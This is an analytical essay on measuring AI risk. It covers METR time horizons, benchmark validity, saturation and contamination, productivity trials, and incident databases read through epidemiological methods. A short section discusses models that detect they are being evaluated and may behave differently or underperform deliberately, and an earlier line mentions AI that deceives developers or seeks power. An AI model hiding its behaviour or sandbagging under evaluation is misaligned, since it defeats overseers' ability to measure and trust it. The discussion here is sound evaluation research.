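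Even a good result would be imprecise. If the indicator gave warning of nine of 12 large attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 43 to 95 percent.

Also, the past attackers were people, mostly criminals and governments, who wanted money or military advantage. An indicator that predicts their attacks may measure how useful AI is to them. Some of the experts in the conditional trees study worried about AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power for themselves. An indicator selected using the record of human attackers could miss that danger, just as Stock and Watson's index, selected using recessions that followed tight money, missed the 1990 recession.

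## Checking what a capability benchmark measures

Comparing scores on a hacking benchmark with past cyberattacks could show that the two rise together, but not why. Most capability benchmarks can't even be compared with past harm, because the harm people worry about hasn't happened. Researchers can still check the steps between score and harm. A high score matters for catastrophe only if it reflects general ability, if that ability carries over to real work, if a system that good at real work could do serious harm, and if the system or someone using it then does that harm.

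Uncertainty builds up quickly along such a chain. Suppose each stage depends only on the one before, and each of the four links has a correlation of 0.8, which would be high. The correlations multiply, so the score's correlation with harm is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the score accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in harm. If the last correlation is only 0.3, the share falls to about 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the last two links well enough to supply real ones. The evidence is best at the start of the chain, where researchers can compare hundreds of scores with each other, and scarce for the stages that involve people or real targets.

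The "time horizon" published by the testing organisation METR is a good example to follow along the chain, because it is probably the best-known measure of AI progress and METR has written openly about the measure's faults.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates for tasks that have no usable times. A model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

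METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (the 50 percent horizon), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file to put the two horizons at about 12 hours and 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Those values imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. On that curve, the model has a 66 percent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 37 percent chance of completing a 30-hour one.

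A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model itself usually works much faster. Its success rate varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task. An engineer who already knew the code would be faster, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if it were measured against that engineer's times.

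### How the measure lost precision

The curve can be estimated precisely only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. By early 2026, few tasks were left that the best models failed. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

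With so few long tasks, a single one can change an estimate substantially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's Joel Becker saying that adding or removing one task might have moved the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for the month it would take.

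The choice of statistical model also matters more near the top of the range. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12 after METR removed a term from its calculations that had wrongly flattened the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes another problem. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it fall more slowly on long tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

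How fast AI appears to be progressing can therefore depend on which of the two horizons is used. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later, the 50 percent horizon doubled from about six hours to 12, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70.

The human times also contain error. According to METR, in about 80 percent of cases a single person's time is within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an estimated length is within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably listed that way partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

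### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had human times for only five of those 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the old and new 50 percent horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
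| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are well within the error bars, but older models moved down and newer ones up, which raises the estimated rate of progress. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection rules.

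An alert set in 2025 for a doubling time of 150 days would have gone off in January 2026 because METR had changed its tasks. Economists have the same problem when a statistical agency revises its figures or the Conference Board replaces a component of its leading index.

The trend does hold up well against errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, counted failed human attempts and allowed for uncertainty in the successful ones. Counting the failures raised individual horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception, that METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers.

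Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of their apparent speed in those years may be an artifact of the scale. The flat stretch doesn't explain the gains since then.

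METR logged no new models on its time-horizon page between 8 May and early October 2026, although companies released several stronger ones in that time. On 20 November it published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that the capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR has extended the range of its measure, but most of the human times are again estimates, so results for the longest tasks still depend largely on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

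### Whether a score reflects general ability

The best argument for benchmarks is that models that do well on one usually do well on others, including tests with quite different content. The trend in time horizons steepened around the start of 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, roughly doubled in speed around the same time. If METR's choice of coding tasks had caused the change, the broader index probably wouldn't show it.

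Benchmarks are also quick and repeatable. METR needs one or two weeks to test a model, and anyone with access can rerun a public benchmark to check the result. Researchers can check forecasts against benchmarks just as quickly. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

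Agreement among benchmarks makes it harder to measure anything other than general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a large set of models on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the single combined score that best accounts for the differences between models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then compared it with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement.

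A correlation of 0.8 means that general capability accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in scores, and the rest includes noise as well as anything specific to truthfulness or ethics. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. On another measure, safety got worse as capability rose, because more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon. The results also depended on the scoring rule. Of two ways to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score followed capability very closely, while a measure of calibration error alone hardly did.

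This means that a test like TruthfulQA adds little to what a general benchmark already shows, though it can still be valid, since more capable models may really state fewer falsehoods. Later work suggests that benchmark scores have a little structure beyond the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a second pattern, which separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the reverse profile.

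Models' abilities also vary more across tasks than the correlations suggest. The correlations show that models rank in roughly the same order from test to test, but every model could still be far better at some things than others. In a note on the method's limits, one of its main designers at METR writes that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

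A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures the property it is named for. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and about half gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject. Many claimed to measure something like "reasoning" without a definition that other researchers would accept, or used whatever questions were easy to get.

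METR's measure meets these standards better than most because it has error bars, human comparisons and a defined unit. Its weak point is the sampling of tasks. Nobody has a list of all software tasks to sample from at random, so "a 12-hour task" means a 12-hour task of the sort METR could write and automatically grade.

### Saturation and contamination

Benchmarks now saturate very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It had distinguished between leading models for 14 months, a short time for an indicator of something that might happen decades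 later.

Errors in a test can keep the maximum score well below 100 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions on MMLU, the test of expert knowledge, contain mistakes, so a model can't score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and Lee notes that the differences could be random.

Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test's questions or answers, and it raises scores without raising ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February that this benchmark of real software faults had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The two errors might cancel out on average but not for individual models, because a model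 that has memorised the expected solution can pass even the tests that reject other correct solutions.

Keeping tasks private is the usual defence against contamination, and comparing results with and without public tasks is a useful check. METR has published about 15 percent of its tasks. Leaving these out barely changes the time horizon of most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over seven. Although the drop looks like contamination, METR thinks it mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning optimisation problems, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good elsewhere, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. METR's explanation is plausible, but a reader can't rule out contamination from the scores alone.

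### Reading a score when the model suspects a test

Some recent models often notice that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so this awareness makes their results much harder to interpret.

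In a hypothetical test of 1,000 scenarios, a model never misbehaves. If all 1,000 count as evidence about normal use, the true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of them, and suspicion changes how it behaves, only the other 40 are informative, and they are compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent. If suspicion doesn't change how it behaves, the 0.3 percent limit still holds, but the score alone isn't enough to determine which limit applies.

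A model that suspects it is being tested might do worse on a capability benchmark than it could, but it can't do better than it is able to. Leaving contamination and cheating aside, its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability. A high score shows ability even if the model knew about the test, but evaluators need separate evidence that the model was trying before they can treat a low score as a sign of inability.

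### From test scores to real work

The most direct way to check whether ability carries over to work is to run an experiment comparing work done with and without the AI. METR did this in early 2025 with sixteen experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, although they had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20 percent.

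At that time models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of about an hour and were improving quickly on every coding benchmark. Someone reading only the benchmarks would have predicted a clear benefit, and so did the economists and AI researchers METR asked. But it is hard for AI to help expert programmers with code they know well, because they have so much knowledge that the model lacks. Benchmark tasks are designed not to require that kind of knowledge.

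METR ran a larger follow-up from August 2025 and reported it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. METR considers both estimates of the time saved unreliable, and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

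For example, suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the others. The average saving is 25 percent, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured average drops to about 17 percent. The increase in AI's usefulness that METR wanted to measure had made the trial harder to run and its results less accurate.

AI models' benchmark� results differ from their performance in real work partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Automatic scoring checks whether code runs correctly, while a project's maintainer also cares whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38 percent, but none of its solutions was good enough to use without changes. In 2026, METR asked project maintainers to review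 AI solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

METR's November 2026 report adds tasks that need judgement and are not scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier and rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. But there are few such tasks, so a trend is hard to estimate.

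AI companies have started to publish results from their own work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80 percent success, the horizons he derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's.

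The 80 percent level probably exaggerates the gap. Suppose 15 percent of real tasks fail however capable the model is, because the request is unclear or a file is missing. To reach 80 percent overall, the model then has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, this higher requirement alone makes the horizon ten times shorter. If a quarter of tasks fail this way, even a perfect model has no 80 percent horizon, because it can succeed on only 75 percent of tasks.

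Impossible tasks affect the 50 percent horizon much less. If the same 15 percent of tasks were impossible, the measured horizon would fall by slightly less than half. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests an internal 50 percent horizon of around two hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite is a working week. The gap is still nearly twentyfold, so Naam's main point holds. However, OpenAI's success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months. Benchmarks seem to have correctly shown that AI was improving fast at real work, but they greatly overstated the level it had reached.

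Outsiders have trouble checking this link at the companies where it matters most. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't compare the evidence behind them with any benchmark.

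### From ability to harm

Knowing how to do something dangerous is different from being able to do it. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) is a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists answered about 22 percent correctly in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 percent correctly. Because the test measures knowledge, these scores don't establish that a beginner with o3 could do what previously took an expert.

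*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of that idea. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with about 7 percent of the others, which is no real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a pooled analysis suggests that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

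The interval is wide enough to include both no help and a large amount of help. The models are also more than a year old, and better ones may well have closed some of the gap. But this link needs evidence from trials like this one, and there is very little of it. Trials of dangerous skills are slow and expensive, while benchmark designers can write a new set of questions in months. Researchers running these trials also have to use harmless substitutes for the thing they are worried about.

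No comparable experiment exists for the last link, from ability to actual harm. An AI that can break into computer networks does damage only if it attacks a target, whether directed by someone or acting on its own, and the target's defences fail. Defenders can use the same AI to find their weaknesses first. Higher scores could therefore be followed by more harm, less harm or no change, depending on whether attackers or defenders adopt the technology faster.

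Low scores can be more informative than high ones, because ability is necessary for harm but not sufficient. If a system that is trying its best fails at tasks much easier than those a catastrophe would require, it can't yet cause a catastrophe by that route, however uncertain the later steps from ability to harm are. A high score only means that the route remains possible. Saturation is therefore a particular problem for people who use benchmarks to judge danger, because they can't rule anything out with a test that every leading model passes. Leading models still fall short on some tests, including METR's judgement tasks, though Opus 5.5 is already close to the threshold on evaluation design.

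## Reading incident counts with the methods of disease surveillance

Unlike benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, incident databases record harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers and editors build mainly from news stories. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

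The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is larger and more automated. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, a record at the time, and averaged 326 a month over six months. By 10 November 2026, it held about 18,935 incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

Other measures are less alarming. In a business survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, although affected organisations had more incidents each in 2025. According to the OECD's monitor page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, describes that share as stable. Epidemiologists often interpret conflicting, incomplete counts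 like these, and some of their methods also apply to AI.

### Three factors in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count mixes three quantities. As a formula,

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity.

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that gives a harm the opportunity to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Reporting propensity is the chance that someone notices and records an incident that happened. These invented figures for a chatbot show how the three can move in different directions:

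| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 12.5 | × 0.625 |
| Total harms | 2,000 | 2,500 | × 1.25 |
| Share of harms that reach the database | 10% | 12% | × 1.2 |
| Incidents in the database | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |

The incident count rises by half, although the harm rate falls by more than a third. Total harm rises by a quarter, so hospitals have more harm to treat even though the chatbot has become safer for each user.

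An incident count alone can't be used to work out use, the harm rate or reporting propensity. The AI Incident Database's total grew by a factor of 1.55 in 2025. Assuming reporting propensity stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 22 percent if use doubled, but rose by 24 percent if use grew by a quarter. There is also no single figure for use, because the database covers robotaxis, chatbots, face recognition and much else.

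The mix of incidents has also changed. Since 2023, according to TIME, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, and a shrinking share to AI that was not capable or robust enough. The total for 2025 therefore measures something different from the total for 2020.

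Reporting propensity is the hardest factor to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases get through each stage, one in 64 reaches the database. If the pass rate at one stage then rises from 50 to 75 percent, the incident count rises by half even if the number of harms stays the same.

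The count also depends on who sends in reports. At the time of the study, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The count could therefore fall if a few of these people changed jobs.

The OECD divides incidents by the total amount of AI news, which roughly corrects for how much journalists write about AI but not for how much people use it. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, incidents would fall as a share of AI news without any improvement in safety.

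### How health agencies judge a surveillance system

In 2001 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems. They cover nine attributes, including sensitivity, positive predictive value, timeliness and representativeness.

The guidelines use "sensitivity" for a system's ability to detect both individual cases and outbreaks. They note that a system that misses many cases can still show a trend if its sensitivity stays fairly constant. This is the best argument for using AI incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues rely on it when they compare one year with the next, since a stable bias cancels out. But the amount of AI journalism has changed a great deal since 2022, so it is risky to assume that the bias has been stable.

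To estimate sensitivity, researchers need a second source. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents of some kind, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database contains half of the incidents in the second. If it also contains half of all incidents, the true total is 60/0.5, or 120. Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that the two sources collect cases independently, but AI incident databases that draw on the same newspapers don't. An incident that no journalist covered will be missing from both, so the estimate will be too low.

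Some industries have good estimates of their reporting systems' sensitivity, meaning the share of incidents the systems capture, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation reporting systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

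Positive predictive value is the share of recorded cases that are real, which here depends on what the user wants to count. The hazards listed by the OECD's monitor in November 2026 included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a Norwegian decision to restrict new data centres. Both may fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, but neither is a near-accident. Hazards made up more than a third of the monitor's entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. One entry listed as an incident involved an AI that deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

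Collecting incident reports more broadly usually raises sensitivity and lowers positive predictive value. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, so its records are better, but they are fewer and arrive more slowly.

Timeliness is how soon an event appears in the data after it happens. Representativeness is how well the recorded cases match the real ones across places and kinds of people. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible events. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager has a good chance of being recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes in a poorer country will probably be missed, even if it harms many more people.

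### Case definitions and denominators

Before epidemiologists count a disease, they write a case definition, which states the symptoms, test results, places and dates that make someone a case. Changing the definition changes the count. The CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, and reported US cases more than doubled that year, mainly because people who were already ill now met the definition.

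The OECD's monitor made a similar change in November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for deciding which news events were incidents. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it then began reclassifying its older entries in the same way. A trend that spans November 2024 is reliable only if the older entries have been reclassified.

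The definition also needs a rule for when two reports concern the same case. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a new event, so a lawsuit two years after a death can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched a filtered set of the monitor's entries for cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

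Their remedy is to write a precise question before looking at any data, in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [harms] per [period]?" One of their questions is how many crashes causing injury or property damage self-driving vehicles had per million miles on US roads. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The count nearly doubled, but without the number of miles driven it doesn't show whether the danger per mile rose.

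But the team estimates that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. The crash figures come from an official source, but the team partly extrapolated the mileage from an industry group's totals and milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo. A fairly large error in the mileage wouldn't change the conclusion, though. The rate would have stayed level only if the vehicles had driven 108 million miles in 2025, 42 percent less than the estimate.

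### Correcting for late reports

Reports of recent events are still arriving, so the latest months in a database look too quiet. Nowcasting corrects for this by using past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by now.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, corrected counts of self-driving incidents for reporting delays. The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, but a few very late reports account for much of that. The team's fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days, with 59 percent of reports arriving within 30 days and 82 percent within 180. If the database holds ten incidents from a month ago, the nowcast (the estimated total once late reports arrive) is 10/0.59, or about 17 incidents.

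The mean probably overstates how long incidents take to enter the database. The 75 incidents had 565 reports, and the mean seems to include follow-up articles as well as the first report of each incident.

Nowcasting works only if new reports arrive about as slowly as old ones did. If journalists have become faster and now report 90 percent of incidents within a month, the ten incidents in the example would imply a true total of about 11, and the nowcast of 17 would show a surge that never happened. Delays do change, and for deepfakes the median delay since 2021 is one day.

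A simpler method is to compare counts made the same length of time after each year ended. Stanford HAI's previous annual report also gave 233 incidents for 2024, so its figures for 2024 and 2025 each seem to date from soon after the year they cover. Comparing them is fairer than comparing today's totals, which change as editors add older incidents.

### Why signals break

Google Flu Trends is the best-known surveillance signal to have worked for a while and then failed. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from searches, with a delay of about a day. The CDC's figures, which came from doctors, took a week or two. Google's engineers built the model by screening 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC.

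*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, analysed what went wrong with Google's flu estimates. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. A simple forecast from the CDC's own slightly old figures had a mean absolute error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did add some information.

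One cause was fitting many series to few outcomes, a problem that also affects recession indices. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season is also in winter. Another cause was Google's changes to its search engine, which began suggesting related searches and later showed possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead people without flu to search for it. In the three-factor formula, reporting propensity rose and the model counted the increase as illness.

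The share of COVID-19 infections that appeared in case counts changed several times because testing changed. In the spring of 2020, few Americans could get a test. CDC researchers tested blood samples from ten places for antibodies and estimated that there had been 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases. Two years later, tests were easy to get, but many people took them at home and did not report the results.

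The UK could measure the effect because its Office for National Statistics also tested a random sample of households. In late March 2022 the survey estimated that 4.9 million people were infected, more than at the peak in January. Reported cases were well below their January peak, so anyone relying on them would have thought the January wave was worse. A random sample avoids this error because the survey team chooses whom to test, although some people refuse.

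Wastewater readings don't depend on anyone taking a test, but the same reading can still reflect different numbers of infections. The amount of virus in a sewer depends on how many people are infected, how much virus each person sheds and how much water dilutes it. Shedding can differ between variants and between people with and without immunity. Many researchers had also calibrated the readings against case counts. Once people moved to home tests, the same amount of virus corresponded to fewer reported cases, so the old calibration no longer worked. Wastewater could still show whether infections in a town were rising or falling from week to week.

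### Media reports against a mandatory record

Self-driving cars in California offer a rare chance to check an AI incident count against better data. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database listed up to four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state.

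The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, which means one accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Shifting the media series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199. No shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation, so late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

The team also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, which range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They applied the same rules to both series and found that the phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

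(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

In months, this is 13 matches where chance would give about eight. (The paper counts 85 months in a period that has 74 on the calendar, so its exact figures may need correcting.)

Part of this poor result was unavoidable. In 54 percent of the months, the AI Incident Database had no self-driving incidents, while the state always had at least one collision, so the phases could not match. The two sources also count different things. The 75 media incidents, which go back to 2014, include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and some happened outside California. The state's list includes any collision, however minor, involving a company testing there. The comparison shows that the media count can't substitute for the state's count, though journalists may still report the crashes that matter most.

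In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its driverless service. Cruise's collisions then fell to nearly zero in the state's records. In the media series, however, measured risk rose over the following six months because the story attracted so much coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but anyone using the media series to judge whether the suspension worked would have concluded that it had made things worse.

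Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical model alone can repair such data, because the database lacks information about exposure. When they divided incidents by miles driven in California, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed flat. They take this as a sign that more driving rather than more danger explains the incidents. That is plausible, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.27), and the team seems to have divided incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

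Their alternative is a panel of experts who read the reports and declare a phase, much as public health officials declare an epidemic. To illustrate it, they read the California reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these roughly matched important changes in the state's data.

This is weaker evidence than the statistical comparison, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and nobody tested whether a second panel would choose the same dates. The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. That assumption is reasonable for robotaxis, but it already implies an answer to whether the harm rate has changed.

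### Separating the trends, or abstaining

Mengesha and colleagues ask for less than a full set of phases. They estimate whether exposure is rising or falling between two periods, do the same for harm per unit of exposure, and combine the answers:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

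The best evidence for an estimate is an official record, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst labels the question "unclassifiable". A simulation then varies the estimates within their margins of error to measure how often each label comes up.

Their main case concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. No official source covers this, so they built the estimate from several pieces:

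- The number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- OpenAI has said that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
- From OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, the team estimated that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

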